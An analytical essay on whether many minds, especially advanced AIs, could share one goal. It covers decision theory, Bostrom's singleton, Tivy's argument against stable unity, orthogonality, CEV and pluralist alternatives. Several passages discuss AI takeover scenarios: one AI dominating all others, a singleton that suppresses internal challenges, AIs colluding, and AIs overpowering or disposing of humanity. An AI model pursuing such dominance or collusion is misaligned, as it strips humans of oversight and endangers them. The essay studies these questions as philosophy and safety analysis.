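# Whether a whole civilisation of intelligences could share one rationality and one goal

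## What it would mean for many minds to have one goal

Writers on the theory of agency disagree about whether a whole civilisation of intelligent beings could pursue a single goal. Some argue that it could not, because a large population of minds always contains rival aims, and some of them say the same of a single mind that is large enough. Others argue that sufficient intelligence would lead to a single goal, either because one agent would outgrow and control the rest or because capable agents would find it worthwhile to combine.

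The dispute now takes place mainly in speculation about artificial intelligence, though most of the arguments come from economics, game theory and logic. Wolf Tivy, in Palladium's *God Hates Singletons* (2023), argued that neither minds nor states can fully unify. He traced the contrary view to the assumptions that an AI able to improve its own design could keep doing so until it far surpassed human civilisation, and that advancing technology concentrates power. The philosopher Nick Bostrom, in *What is a Singleton?* (2005), judged it more likely than not that intelligent life from Earth will end up under one top-level decision-maker. Millidge (2026) considered a multipolar world more likely, in which several powerful agents remain and none can overrule the rest. A reader could accept parts of all three positions, because a world could have one top-level decision-maker without all its minds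 sharing one goal.

### Agents, objectives and utility functions

An agent is anything usefully described as choosing actions to bring about some outcomes rather than others. Korinek and Balwit (2022) adopted a similar definition in *Aligned with Whom?*, using the example of a driver who sees someone walking straight towards a crosswalk. The driver predicts better by supposing that the person wants to cross than by working out where each leg movement will lead. This kind of description is often useful for a walking robot, a company or a government, but rarely for a rock. Because usefulness comes in degrees, agency has no sharp boundary. The definition also allows a population of agents to be an agent itself.

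An agent's objective is what its choices aim at. To have a single objective, the agent must also have one ranking of outcomes that settles every trade-off. A government that wants both security and liberty has a single objective only if there is a fact about how much liberty it would give up for any amount of security, and vice versa.

A utility function puts numbers on such a ranking. It assigns a number to each outcome so that the agent always prefers the option with the higher expected number, which is the average of the possible outcomes' numbers weighted by their probabilities. The mathematician John von Neumann and the economist Oskar Morgenstern worked out in 1944 when an agent's preferences can take this form. They considered preferences over lotteries, that is, options that lead to various outcomes with known probabilities, and imposed four conditions:

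- Completeness: given any two options, the agent prefers one of them or is indifferent.
- Transitivity: an agent that likes B at least as much as A, and C at least as much as B, likes C at least as much as A.
- Continuity: if B ranks between A and C, some lottery between A and C is exactly as good as B.
- Independence: if the agent likes B at least as much as A, it still does when each is only a possible prize, with the same probability, in two lotteries that are otherwise identical.

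An example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Decision Theory* (2015) shows how to assign the numbers. A traveller prefers Cardiff to Bangkok and Bangkok to Amsterdam. If Amsterdam has utility 0 and Cardiff has utility 1, we can find Bangkok's utility by offering her a choice between Bangkok for certain and a lottery between the other two. If she is indifferent when the lottery has a 3/4 chance of Cardiff, Bangkok's utility is 3/4 × 1 + 1/4 × 0 = 0.75. We can then predict that she will take the lottery if the chance of Cardiff rises to 80 per cent and refuse it at 70 per cent. The zero and the unit are arbitrary, as they are on a thermometer. If Amsterdam is 1 and Cardiff is 5, Bangkok is 4 and all her choices stay the same.

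Von Neumann and Morgenstern proved that an agent's preferences meet the four conditions if and only if some utility function represents them in this way, and that the function is unique apart from its zero and unit. (The proof also assumes that the agent treats a lottery over lotteries as equivalent to the simple lottery with the same final odds.)

This result is weaker than people sometimes think. The agent need only choose as if it were maximising utility; it need not calculate anything or have the concept of utility. The theorem also places no limit on what the agent wants. An agent indifferent between all outcomes meets every condition, and Drexler (2019) pointed out in *Reframing Superintelligence* that trivial agents can satisfy them easily. Nor does the result allow comparisons between one agent's utilities and another's. Two travellers might give identical numbers to the three cities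 even though Cardiff delights one and is only the least bad option for the other. Because the theorem concerns one agent's preferences, it does not imply that a group of such agents has a utility function, a point Drexler made about systems built from many AI components. Later theorems by John Harsanyi and Kenneth Arrow address whether anyone could construct one for the group.

People have also long argued over whether rationality requires the four conditions at all. A fairly concrete defence of Transitivity is that someone who swaps A for B and B for C, and then pays to swap C for A, ends up with A again and less money. Independence is harder to defend against a case that the economist Maurice Allais devised. Many people prefer a certain $2,400 to a draw from 100 tickets in which 33 pay $2,500, 66 pay $2,400 and one pays nothing. Yet the same people prefer a draw in which 33 tickets pay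 $2,500 to one in which 34 pay $2,400, when all the other tickets pay nothing. In each choice, 66 tickets pay the same whichever option one takes. Without those tickets the two choices are identical, so the switch violates Independence. Many people who switch see nothing irrational in doing so.

Completeness is the condition that matters most for a whole civilisation. A rational person probably does not have to be able to rank two more people learning to read against two more people living to sixty. If a perfectly rational agent can leave such comparisons unranked, then greater rationality does not by itself lead an agent, or a society, towards a single objective.

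### One mind, one objective, one set of rules

A population is unified when its members' choices all serve one objective, whether the members are parts of one mind or separate minds. Minds with different objectives that live under common rules are sometimes loosely called unified, but they do not meet this definition. If one member of a unified population were given all the relevant information and the power to settle some matter for everybody, it would make no difference which member was chosen. This can be used to test whether a population is unified.

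An army comes close to being many minds with one goal. Korinek and Balwit observe that military leaders try to instil goals in their subordinates. If the leaders succeeded completely, a private and a general who knew the same facts would agree on how many soldiers a bridge was worth, though they would still be separate minds with separate duties. Real armies fall short of this even when their members are loyal. Tivy's Palladium essay lists military branches among the bodies whose practical incentives clash although they agree on ultimate values. A navy and an air force may both want victory and still fight over the budget. Shared values are therefore weaker evidence of unity than they seem, because unity depends on how the members choose.

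The owner of a firm usually cannot instil a goal in an employee, and instead pays her to act as if she shared it. The two start with different objectives and the owner cannot watch everything, so the contract tries to make it profitable for her to serve the owner's interest. Korinek and Balwit argue that instilling a goal and paying for the matching conduct are fundamentally equivalent, since both aim at the same actions. This is right as long as the incentives hold, but if the employee could set her own salary, the difference between her objective and the owner's would show immediately.

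Competitors in a market are far from sharing one goal. Two companies that compete for the same customers want opposite outcomes, since each gains market share at the other's expense. Each can obey every law and still want the whole market for itself. The law limits what the companies may do but does not rank the outcomes that remain, and a single goal would have to rank them. A civilisation of law-abiding agents could therefore be peaceful and prosperous without sharing a goal.

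### The Prisoner's Dilemma

It might seem that agents who each choose rationally must, between them, produce a rational result. The standard counterexample is the Prisoner's Dilemma, which Merrill Flood and Melvin Dresher studied at the RAND Corporation in 1950. Two players, who cannot make a binding agreement, each choose whether to cooperate or defect. With the payoffs that the New World Encyclopedia's *Prisoner's Dilemma* uses, the first number in each cell going to the player on the left, the game looks like this:

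| | Other cooperates | Other defects |
|---|---|---|
| Cooperate | 3, 3 | 0, 5 |
| Defect | 5, 0 | 1, 1 |

If the other player cooperates, defecting earns 5 instead of 3, and if the other player defects, defecting earns 1 instead of 0. Defecting is better either way, so both players defect and get 1 each, when they could have had 3 by cooperating.

An outcome is Pareto-optimal when no available change would make one party better off without making another worse off. Mutual defection is not Pareto-optimal, because both players would do better under mutual cooperation. The other three outcomes all are, including the two in which one player gets 5 and the other gets nothing, so an outcome can be Pareto-optimal and still be grossly unfair.

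Agents can face the same dilemma whatever goals they rationally pursue, selfish or not, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Prisoner's Dilemma*. Two relief agencies, each devoted to a different country, could face exactly these payoffs, counted in lives instead of points. More intelligence would not help in a single round, since the argument for defecting requires only that each player know its own payoffs.

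A shared objective removes the trap. If both players care only about the total, the cells are worth 6, 5, 5 and 2 to each of them, and cooperating is better whatever the other does. (Adding the points assumes that a point is worth the same to both players, which utility theory alone does not establish.) Enforcement also works. If the players keep their original goals but a referee fines every defector 3 points, defecting against a cooperator yields 2, while cooperating yields 3. Defecting against a defector yields −2, while cooperating yields 0. Both pairs end up cooperating, and an onlooker could not tell them apart unless the fines stopped, which would give the second pair reason to defect again.

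### Singletons

Bostrom's singleton is, in effect, that referee on the scale of a world. In 2005, writing up informal remarks from 2002, he defined it as a world order with "a single decision-making agency at the highest level". The agency must be able to prevent any internal or external threat to its supremacy and to control the major features of its domain, such as taxation and the allocation of territory. A government of the whole Earth would not be a singleton if there were independent space colonies within reach. The universe could hold many singletons if they were too far apart to affect one another.

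Bostrom's singleton could take very different forms. A democratic world republic would qualify, as would a world dictatorship or a superintelligent machine that nobody could threaten or thwart. A moral code could also be a singleton, without any ruler. If the code requires its followers to favour one another, holdouts have a selfish reason to join once enough agents have adopted it and can check on one another. If it also prescribes enough to coordinate the whole of society, it amounts to a singleton. For Bostrom, all these forms share the ability to solve global coordination problems such as arms races.

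A singleton need not be a single mind, or even unified. Bostrom says one could contain a great variety of independent agents with disparate goals, as a liberal democracy does. His concept therefore differs from the one his critic Tivy attacks by more than their conclusions suggest. Tivy argues against a stable agency with one value system that shapes the entire future. A world republic that kept the peace and otherwise let its citizens want what they liked would meet Bostrom's definition without having such a system.

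One further form on Bostrom's list, in which all sufficiently advanced individuals or cultures come to accept fundamentally the same values, would be unified in the full sense. The main reason to doubt that intelligence alone would produce this agreement is the orthogonality thesis. *The Superintelligent Will* (Bostrom, 2012) proposes, with some caveats, that an agent of almost any degree of intelligence could have almost any final goal, meaning a goal it pursues for its own sake. If the thesis is true, two agents could want different things however intelligent they were. But the thesis is about which agents are possible, not which ones will exist. Agents that descend from a common ancestor, or that survive the same competition, might share a goal for reasons unrelated to their intelligence.

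### Four senses of "possible"

Someone who calls a civilisation-wide objective impossible could be denying any of four things, and evidence against one may not count against the others.

Someone who denies that many minds could have one goal may mean that no one can define their joint objective. Defining it means saying which single ranking of outcomes counts as the group's own when its members rank outcomes differently. Deriving this ranking from the members' rankings or utility functions is called aggregation, and it may turn out that no method of aggregation meets every reasonable demand. No amount of intelligence could remove this limit, because it would be a limit of logic.

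The objective may also be well defined but impossible to compute, or impossible to get the members to accept. Everyone may prefer A to B and A to C, yet disagree about B and C, and Korinek and Balwit expect more such gaps as groups grow. A partial ranking like this can guide much policy, but it is not a single objective, because it does not rank the options the members disagree about.

Another doubt is whether a world of many agents could come to share one goal. One route is dominance, in which one agent gets far enough ahead to control all the others. Whether a lead could grow that large was central to a debate between Robin Hanson and Eliezer Yudkowsky. Another route is merger, in which agents hand their resources to a successor that pursues a compromise between their goals. The earlier difficulties affect merger more, because it needs a compromise that the parties can define and accept,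 whereas a dominant agent can impose the goal it already has. A proof that fair aggregation is impossible would therefore not weaken the case for dominance.

Last, a unified order might form but not stay unified. Bostrom thinks a singleton could be permanently stable if surveillance and other security technologies let it stop internal challenges before they grew. Tivy argues instead that, without an outside enemy to unite them, the factions inside any such power would compete for sovereignty, and the original values would not survive the struggle.

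## The case that unity is impossible

*God Hates Singletons*, an essay by Wolf Tivy in Palladium, the political philosophy magazine he edited, argues that no agent can keep its goals or remain a single agent. Tivy was responding to a view in AI alignment, the field that tries to make AI systems pursue the goals their makers intend. Many people in the field expected one AI to become powerful enough to determine the whole future, so they thought the first such AI had to have the right goals. Tivy argues that good goals would not be enough, because the AI would also have to keep them and remain a single agent.

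Researchers at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), led by Eliezer Yudkowsky, spent about twenty years looking for a mathematical design that could. The ideal agent would modify itself only when it had strong reason to believe its values would survive the change. It would also provably cooperate with its own copies, so that its data centres in the western and eastern United States never ended up at war. Tivy accepts that a solution would probably lead to a singleton. His case that there is none has five premises:

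1. A successful value system changes the world until its own concepts no longer fit.
2. Uncertainty and specialisation force any large agent to create sub-agents, which are parts that pursue aims of their own. Their practical interests conflict even when they agree on ultimate values.
3. Without an outside enemy, nothing compels these parts to cooperate, and they compete for control.
4. Formal limits on self-reference prevent a reasoning system from fully modelling its own consequences, so no design can guarantee that it will hold together.
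5. Nobody can calculate in advance which values are worth having. Agents can only try them out in varied offspring and see which survive.

From these premises he concludes that "Taking over the world is fatal" to any agent that tries it.

### Changing concepts and rival parts

Tivy uses liberty as an example of a concept that has outgrown its world. It was clear enough to Americans in the 18th century, but he thinks its own success has since made it partly ambiguous, partly futile and partly harmful. For instance, a printer's right to publish pamphlets does not settle whether a company may choose by algorithm what a billion people read. People cope by letting their values shift and hoping the new ones suit the new world, but an AI appointed to protect a particular set of values would fail at its job if it did the same.

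This premise is mainly about how concepts change over time. If everyone revised their idea of liberty in the same way, the population would stay unified, though it would no longer serve its founders' objective. The metre, for example, was once defined as the length of a metal bar. Scientists have redefined it more than once, and engineers everywhere adopted the new definitions. Liberty is harder to redefine because any new definition makes some people worse off, and they have reason to resist it. So changing concepts threaten unity mostly when the population already contains rival interests.

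The premise about sub-agents is meant to explain where the rivals come from. Intelligence agencies, profit-driven industries and powerful cities all develop their own politics, and Tivy thinks no ruler can govern them by a rational scheme and keep them working. On this view, even a superintelligent dictator would either lose control as the sub-agents learned to evade him or absorb so much of their conflict into his own thinking that he was no longer coherent.

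But departments that agree on ultimate values become rivals only if their members gain from their own department's growth or the departments disagree about what works. A designer who could choose what the members wanted might remove the first cause, but the second is harder to remove. Two doctors who want only their patient's recovery can disagree about whether to operate, and if each thinks the other's treatment would be fatal, their shared aim gives each a reason to stop the other.

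### A choice between two technologies

Tivy illustrates this with a civilisation that does not know whether to develop an industrial technology or a more organic and ecological one. He expects superintelligent agents to face a similar choice, perhaps between something like industry and self-replicating nanotechnology. He thinks it may be impossible to settle such questions without building both systems and comparing them.

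Suppose a world government faces this choice and all its members want civilisation to flourish for as long as possible. It gives each technology a continent. After a few generations, each continent has engineers who know only its methods and cities that would starve without its supply chains. The two systems compete for space and resources and are toxic to each other. Runoff from the factories kills the engineered forests, and organisms that escape from the forests eat the factories' plastics.

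The government now wants to close down the worse system. Most of its evidence comes from the two continents, and each has reason to exaggerate its own results. They have also come to measure flourishing differently, one by output and the other by the health of its forests, so both can claim to have won by the standard that everybody once shared. A common enemy might lead them to put the quarrel aside, but without one, the continent that expects to lose may do better to seize the government than to obey it.

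The government might have tried to design both administrations so that the loser would step down, but it could not have proved that the design would work on successors it could not predict. It also could not have calculated the answer instead of running the experiment, because it built both systems only when calculation failed.

Much of the trouble comes from the scale of the experiment. A drug company can develop two compounds, drop one and move its team to another project. The team loses little, and courts and police can stop it from seizing the laboratory. A top-level government has no court above it, which supports Tivy's point, but it could still reduce the stakes. It could test parts of each technology separately or promise the losers an equal share of the winner's output. An AI could run both trials with copies of one program, none of which would lose a home or a career when a trial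 ended. Some choices probably have to be tested on whole societies, but it is not obvious that many do.

### Logic and precedent

Only the premise about self-reference rests on proven theorems, such as Kurt Gödel's incompleteness theorems. Tivy himself calls them suggestive. The theorems limit what certain formal systems can prove about themselves, but an agent that cannot prove it will stay coherent may still stay coherent.

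The premises about changing concepts and about trying out values each have a little logical support. Any model simpler than the world must leave something out, and anyone who could predict which values would work best could adopt them directly. But the omitted part may never matter to the agent's goal, and the values that matter most may be predictable. The claims that sub-agents become rivals, and that rivals fight for control when they have no enemy, are generalisations from human minds and states.

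Tivy argues, and repeated in a talk, *Make Yourself Human Again* (Tivy, 2024), that human beings prove general intelligence is possible, but that we have no such proof for the stability a singleton would need. The only strongly stable values he finds come directly from a system's need to survive and propagate itself, and even those often break down.

This is a good reason not to take unity for granted. But we can't infer that unity is impossible from never having observed it unless we know that past cases covered the relevant possibilities. Every mind we have observed over a long period is a product of evolution, and every state has consisted of such minds. No king could make a thousand copies of a loyal minister, inspect the minister's thoughts or restore him to an earlier state. A software agent might be able to do all of this with its parts. If human factions arise from private ambition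 and secrecy, their history is weak evidence about populations that lack both, but it is strong evidence if factions arise because no large body can gather all its information in one place. The argument about sub-agents therefore matters more than the list of failed empires.

Tivy takes MIRI's failure as a sign that the problem may have no solution, but Yudkowsky, who led the work, does not. In *AGI Ruin* (Yudkowsky, 2022), a list of reasons to expect advanced AI to kill everyone, he wrote that his pessimism was not about anything being impossible in principle. He usually imagines a textbook from a hundred years in the future that contains all the simple ideas that work robustly in practice, but nobody has those ideas yet. Twenty years of failure at one small institute is decent evidence that the problem is hard, but fairly weak evidence that it is insoluble.

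### How much unity is enough

Tivy concedes that agents can be approximately unified when they have material reasons to cooperate. How unified a singleton must be depends on what it is trying to do. Bostrom suggested that a superintelligent singleton might enforce only a few background conditions, such as security, and be almost undetectable in its inhabitants' daily lives. Such a singleton could let both continents continue their experiments and intervene only if one attacked the other. It would not have to define liberty for all time or choose between industry and forests.

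Bostrom proposed that a singleton might increase its internal diversity by using evolutionary algorithms, which generate variants and keep the more successful ones. A good singleton might also maintain a range of different societies, so that a failure in one could be a warning to the others. Trying out values in varied offspring is therefore compatible with a singleton, though not with a population whose members all serve one objective.

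How long the unity has to last also matters. If a unified order has a 0.1 per cent chance of breaking up each year, its chance of lasting a century is about 90 per cent, and a century is long enough to do a great deal that nobody could reverse. Its chance of lasting 10,000 years is only about 1 in 22,000. If the annual risk instead halved every century, the order would have about an 82 per cent chance of lasting for ever. Tivy can grant that unity might last for centuries and still deny that it could be permanent. Anyone who believes in a permanent singleton needs a reason to expect the risk to keep falling.

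The alignment researcher Tamsin Leake was replying to a different argument, that nobody could keep an advanced AI under control. Leake argued that an aligned singleton would be intelligent enough to foresee such a failure and would choose another policy. It would make conditions throughout the universe depend on its deliberate decisions and not on selection. A comment on *The Control Problem*, an essay about whether controlling AI is possible at all, goes further. The first aligned AI could design a successor that used error-correcting codes, which let computers detect and repair damaged data. With enough of these codes, the successor's copies would suffer almost no corruption before the heat death of the universe.

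This is the best answer to Tivy's historical evidence, because no past state could protect itself in this way, but it is less convincing about changing concepts. Error correction can preserve every letter of an instruction to protect liberty without settling what the instruction requires in a world its author never imagined. Perfect copies can also come to disagree if they receive different information. Leake's singleton would have to foresee these disagreements and act on them as one agent, and she and Tivy would dispute whether a large agent could do so.

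### The orthogonality thesis

Tivy infers from the impossibility of stable unity that the orthogonality thesis is false. But the version he rejects says that intelligence could *stably* serve any value system, whereas the usual thesis is only about which agents are possible. Even the stronger form in *Orthogonality Thesis*, an entry in the online reference work Arbital, adds only that pursuing a goal involves no difficulty beyond that of the goal itself.

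In Arbital's example, an alien offers people a million dollars' worth of new wealth for every paperclip they make. People would have no special difficulty working out how to make lots of paperclips, and an agent that wanted paperclips for their own sake could reason the same way. Tivy's premises do not rule out such an agent. At most, they show that it would eventually stop wanting paperclips.

His argument works better against the bolder claim that we should expect almost no relationship between intelligence and motivation. *A tale of 2.5 orthogonality theses* accuses writers of inferring this claim from the mere possibility of such agents. The claim is false if some goals are harder to keep than others.

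*No Strong Orthogonality From Selection Pressure* (2026) defends this narrower conclusion and concedes that a highly intelligent AI devoted to making paperclips is logically possible. It argues that as such an AI learned more physics, it would have to keep translating between what it knew and the everyday idea of a paperclip, and that rivals without this burden might outcompete it. The essay also admits that an AI with a crude goal might need to win only once, after which it would have no rivals. It answers that the winner would still have to repair itself, police its descendants and anticipate unfamiliar threats. It would, but an AI that wants paperclips has as much reason to do these things as any other agent, so the pressure to stay intelligent is not by itself pressure to change goals.

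### What disunity would mean for humans

Tivy thinks a singleton is impossible, but he also thinks that nobody can make artificial general intelligence (AI with the full range of human intellectual abilities) safe in the long term, and that it will cause human extinction if it works. He would still slow the growth of computing power and keep making AI systems more careful and open to correction, because a slower transition would probably preserve more of what matters. He expects war, politics, friendship and religion to outlast humanity. He also suggests that the evolutionary process that created human values may itself be good, whereas Yudkowsky considers those values a lucky accident. This disagreement does not affect whether unity is possible.

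Disunity alone does not imply extinction. The argument also needs Tivy's claim, made in his talk, that humans owe their place in the world to a monopoly on intelligent agency and would lose to competitors that could outthink them. That prospect would be just as worrying with only one competitor.

*The Many Kings Problem*, a self-published work, starts from the disunity of AIs and reaches the opposite conclusion. It holds that any AI population developed enough to dispose of humans would be unable to agree to do it, so humans might survive. But one faction might be strong enough to act alone. A group can also destroy a population without any collective decision, as farmers have done by draining marshes one field at a time and wiping out the species that lived there.

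Tivy's prediction has a similar gap. Some of the rival AIs might protect humans because they found them useful as allies or cared about them. Once AIs could overpower humanity, human survival under a singleton or among rivals would depend on whether an agent strong enough to protect people wanted to do so.

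## The case that order needs no common objective

Tivy argues that a single goal could not last. Several other writers argue that a single goal is unnecessary, because a large population of capable agents could be productive and stable without any objective of its own, much as a city's traffic keeps moving although its drivers have thousands of different destinations. These writers don't claim that unity is impossible, but if they are right, the need for order gives agents less reason to unify than one might expect.

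### A collection of services

Drexler argued against the habit in AI safety of assuming that we can or must treat a system of superintelligent agents as a single agent. He instead described AI services, which are systems that perform particular tasks, such as translating a text. One of these tasks is developing new services, so a collection of services could keep improving even if none of them modified itself.

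Drexler's argument starts with a single service. If we call it an agent and require it to meet the von Neumann–Morgenstern conditions, we learn very little about it, since trivial agents meet them too. An agent that acts only once can't violate them, because it never makes a second choice that could conflict with the first. A translation program that works as a fixed function can't violate them either, however much knowledge and reasoning go into each translation. Drexler also draws on the orthogonality thesis, which people more often cite to show that an AI could have dangerous goals. If the thesis is true, a highly intelligent system could have no goal beyond finishing one translation.

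Drexler then puts the services together. There is no standard way to add up the utilities of different agents, and rational agents may not reach a Pareto-optimal outcome, as the Prisoner's Dilemma shows. This can be an advantage for the person using the system. One of Drexler's examples is the generative adversarial network, in which, for example, one program produces fake images and another tries to tell them from real ones. In the simplest version, one program's gain equals the other's loss, so their combined score is always the same and trying to maximise it would give them no direction. Competition between the programs improves the images.

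Drexler's most basic objection to treating several agents as one is that an outsider can choose between competing agents. A homeowner who doubts a builder's estimate can show it to another builder. If we treat the two builders as a single agent, we wrongly assume that she can't do this.

This is right, but she benefits only if the builders are competing. If they have secretly agreed on prices, she will learn nothing from calling the second one. Drexler thinks designers can prevent collusion between AI systems, partly because a fixed function cannot negotiate. This protection is weaker for systems that remember past dealings and can adapt to one another.

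He also concedes that people could combine services into a unitary agent, and that evolutionary pressures could produce one without anybody intending it, as they produced humans from simpler ancestors. He calls this a real concern, though he expects researchers to have plenty of experience with smaller unwanted interactions by then. So his argument shows that a collection of services need not become one agent, but whether it does depends on what people build and what selection favours.

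The services have users with their own objectives. Drexler's account explains how one person could get good work out of a thousand services with no common aim, but not what happens when a billion people ask their services for incompatible things.

### Permanent disagreement

In *Societal and technological progress as sewing an ever-growing, ever-changing, patchy, and polychrome quilt* (2025), Leibo, Vezhnevets and colleagues address the problem of incompatible demands. Most of these researchers work at Google DeepMind, but they were giving their own opinions. They criticise what they call the Axiom of Rational Convergence, which holds that rational agents with enough time, information and reasoning ability, and free from bias and coercion, would eventually arrive at the same beliefs, values or plans. They think much work on AI alignment relies on this axiom, often without stating it.

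Leibo and colleagues call convergence optional by analogy with Euclid's parallel postulate, which in its usual modern form says that exactly one parallel to a given line passes through any point outside it. The postulate gives us the geometry of a flat plane, but replacing it can give us the equally consistent geometry of a sphere or a saddle-shaped surface. They suspect that a theory of AI safety can likewise do without convergence.

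The analogy with geometry makes Leibo and colleagues' meaning clear but gives little support to their view. Mathematicians proved that the parallel postulate is independent of Euclid's other axioms by constructing geometries in which only that postulate fails, but AI ethics has no agreed list of axioms on which to try this. Which geometry fits the Earth's surface is also a question of fact. Leibo and colleagues accept a similar point, since they say that we should study empirically whether human conversation converges.

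They believe that some disagreements survive education, information and time to think. As evidence, they cite Graham, Haidt and Nosek, who found that liberals and conservatives rely on different sets of moral foundations, and Taber and Lodge, who studied how unconscious motives affect political reasoning. They also cite Iyengar and Massey on the difficulty of communicating science in a "post-truth" society.

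This is good evidence that real people will go on disagreeing. It is weaker evidence against the axiom, which is about ideal conditions. If unconscious motives distort political reasoning, people without those motives might agree more, so Taber and Lodge's work could even support the axiom. Leibo and colleagues also refuse to assume convergence on questions of fact, which they don't need to do. The disagreement that matters here is about goals, and it can persist when the facts are agreed. Two countries at war, for example, can agree about the range of a missile but not about what to aim it at.

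Their practical argument doesn't depend on refuting the axiom, because nobody lives in ideal conditions. Societies already hold together without agreement, and they do it through conventions, courts, legislatures and habits of compromise. A litigant may accept a judge's unfavourable ruling because she thinks the procedure was fair. Other people comply because the state forces them to, because the system benefits them, or just because they are used to it. Leibo and colleagues borrow the philosopher Richard Rorty's image of a patchwork quilt, in which the patches keep their own patterns and the stitching holds them together. They propose four principles for fitting AI into such a society:

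- Contextual grounding: an AI system should have information about where and among whom it is working. A joke that suits a comedy-writing assistant may be unacceptable from technical support.
- Community customisation: communities should be able to shape the norms of the systems they use, within limits set by the wider society.
- Continual adaptation: systems should keep learning from approval and disapproval as norms change.
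- Polycentric governance: users, developers, platforms and regulators should each have some authority, so that no one body decides everything.

### Coherent extrapolated volition

Leibo and colleagues contrast their approach with Yudkowsky's in *Coherent Extrapolated Volition* (2004). Yudkowsky suggested that a superintelligent AI should begin by working out what humanity would want if we "knew more, thought faster, were more the people we wished we were" and had grown up further together. He starts with the example of Fred, who asks for box A because he thinks it contains a diamond, but the diamond is in box B. In one sense Fred wants box B, and handing him box A would not help him. Coherent extrapolated volition, or CEV, applies the same idea to questions that Fred has never considered and might need years of education to understand.

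Yudkowsky expected the extrapolation to go wrong in various ways. It might be unpredictable, which he called spread, or self-contradictory, which he called muddle, as with someone who would refuse a banana if he got one and complain if he didn't. It might also reach a conclusion so remote from a person's present thinking that nobody could explain it to him. Wishes cohere when many people's extrapolated wishes strongly agree, with little spread or muddle and no strong opposition. This is not a majority vote, since a strong, clear preference of 10 per cent of humanity might outweigh a weak, muddled preference of 60 per cent. Ruling out a narrow range of futures would take less agreement than steering towards one.

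Where humanity's course depends on decisions that people have not yet made, coherent extrapolated volition (CEV) should leave the options open and wait. If spread and muddle are too great, the AI must not guess, and should put the question aside and call a programmer, suspend itself, or shut down in a controlled way. Arbital's later *Coherent extrapolated volition (alignment target)* keeps the basic condition that the AI acts only to the extent that most existing people, once extrapolated, would want the same things. For instance, nearly everyone might want not to be turned into paperclips.

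Yudkowsky was tentative about these ideas. In the same essay, he moved his rules about coherence from the core of the design to optional additions, partly because a rule requiring compromise is hard to remove if removing it also requires compromise. He meant CEV only as a starting point, which could replace itself with a constitution, a legislative procedure or something else if humanity wanted that.

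Leibo and colleagues acknowledge that careful versions of CEV allow for much uncertainty, but still think it treats disagreement as noise for idealisation to filter out. The criticism is partly fair, because CEV gives people's idealised wishes priority over their actual ones. But CEV does not assume that everyone would agree. Yudkowsky himself thought it quite unlikely that there was a grand unifying theory of what to care about. Where wishes do not cohere, CEV produces only a partial ranking of outcomes, and people would need courts and bargaining to deal with the rest, as they do in the quilt.

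The two proposals differ more over power. CEV needs an AI strong enough to act for the whole species and reliable enough to hold back where the species is divided. Leibo and colleagues want to prevent any agent from becoming that strong. They also fear that the search for one true set of values would become coercive, because people whose views did not fit the chosen model of rationality would be dismissed.

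### Reflection and trade

How often CEV could act would depend on how much people's values converged as they reflected. In Forethought's *Convergence and Compromise* (2025), Fin Moorhouse and William MacAskill think it unlikely that most people with power would come to accept the correct moral view and act on it, even under reasonably good conditions.

Moorhouse and MacAskill point out that health, wealth and autonomy, which people already agree are good, are useful for almost any purpose. Someone who cares only about pleasure and someone who cares only about satisfying preferences would both like better medicine. But if technology could redesign minds, the first might aim for undifferentiated bliss with hardly any preferences, and the second might think that such a life had lost most of its value. People who agreed when resources were scarce could therefore disagree once they had more power.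 Existing agreement may also reflect pressure to conform. The Mormon Church gave up polygamy in 1890, after intense pressure from the US government, and most Mormons now disapprove of the practice.

They picture moral reflection as an at least partly random walk. Two people who set out from the same spot will still be close together after 10 metres, but perhaps not after 100 miles. If every step is random and independent, the typical distance between them grows with the square root of the number of steps, so a hundred times as much reflection would leave them ten times as far apart. This assumes that nothing draws the walkers towards the same place. In mathematics, for example, people who think for longer usually come closer to agreement, because they find one another's mistakes.

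Ethics might work like mathematics if there are moral facts to discover. Moorhouse and MacAskill reply that the facts might be so strange that people would learn them and not care, or would prefer not to learn them. If there are no moral facts, people have to choose how to reflect, for instance how to weigh their first intuitions against simplicity. Different choices could lead to different values even if nobody made a mistake. Two people might both become classical utilitarians, who want the greatest total wellbeing, and still disagree about which experiences are best.

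This second half of the argument is more convincing, because the first depends on a guess about what would motivate people. But Moorhouse and MacAskill set a very high standard of agreement throughout, asking whether people would agree closely enough to achieve most of the value the future could hold. People could fall far short of this and still agree on enough for CEV to prevent a catastrophe.

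They think the likeliest route to a very good future is for some people to converge and then trade with the others. In their example, Annie cares a lot about recycling and Bob cares a lot about preventing litter. Bob agrees to recycle if Annie stops littering, and both think the world is better for it. Such trade gives people some of the benefits of a common objective while their objectives stay different.

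It also gives them new ways to exploit one another. Annie could litter more than she otherwise would, so that Bob has to offer her more to stop. Moorhouse and MacAskill count such threats among the problems for moral trade. Even without threats, the deal is worth little to Bob if Annie can go back to littering when he isn't looking.

### Voluntary cooperation

*Gaming the Future*, a book from the Foresight Institute, a non-profit that promotes new technologies, extends the idea of trade to a whole civilisation. Its chapter on AI, *Welcome New Players*, describes civilisation as a superintelligence that already exists. Millions of people and institutions make requests of one another and solve problems that none could solve alone. Civilisation has no utility function, and according to the book, civilisation's intelligence and safety both depend on not having one. The book proposes aiming for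 a system that "never has to come to an agreement about any one thing".

The model is the US Constitution, which set institutions with conflicting ends against one another and gave each limited means. The framers wanted to avoid tyranny and did not expect to serve everybody's interests perfectly. AI systems could join a similar framework. An AI that wanted more resources would do no harm if it could get them only through voluntary exchange, so nobody would have to judge whether its final goals were good. As long as every agent is small compared with the rest, each has an interest in keeping a framework that lets it benefit from the others' work.

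The book adds that trying to create a singleton would be dangerous even if creating one were impossible. A nuclear power that expected a rival's AI to take over the world soon would have a reason to attack first.

Peter McCluskey replied in *Cooperation with and between AGI's* (2022), a post on his blog Bayesian Investor, that he doubted a single goal would lead to Soviet-style central planning. Some companies give their employees shares so that everyone wants higher profits, and these companies may do less central planning because they trust their employees more. An AI with one goal could likewise run competing teams with different strategies and different models of the world. This reply is strong because the book's examples show that a civilisation benefits from many sources of knowledge and many independent attempts, and a population with one objective could have both.

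McCluskey also thought it unclear what counts as voluntary. The principle of voluntary exchange works only after somebody has decided who owns what. For example, some Amish communities object to putting bright colours on their buggies, while governments want orange safety triangles on any buggy that uses the road. Which side is imposing on the other depends on who has a right to the road. Similarly, the heat from a very large population of AIs might one day restrict life on Earth, and it is unclear whether that would be an involuntary interaction with humans.

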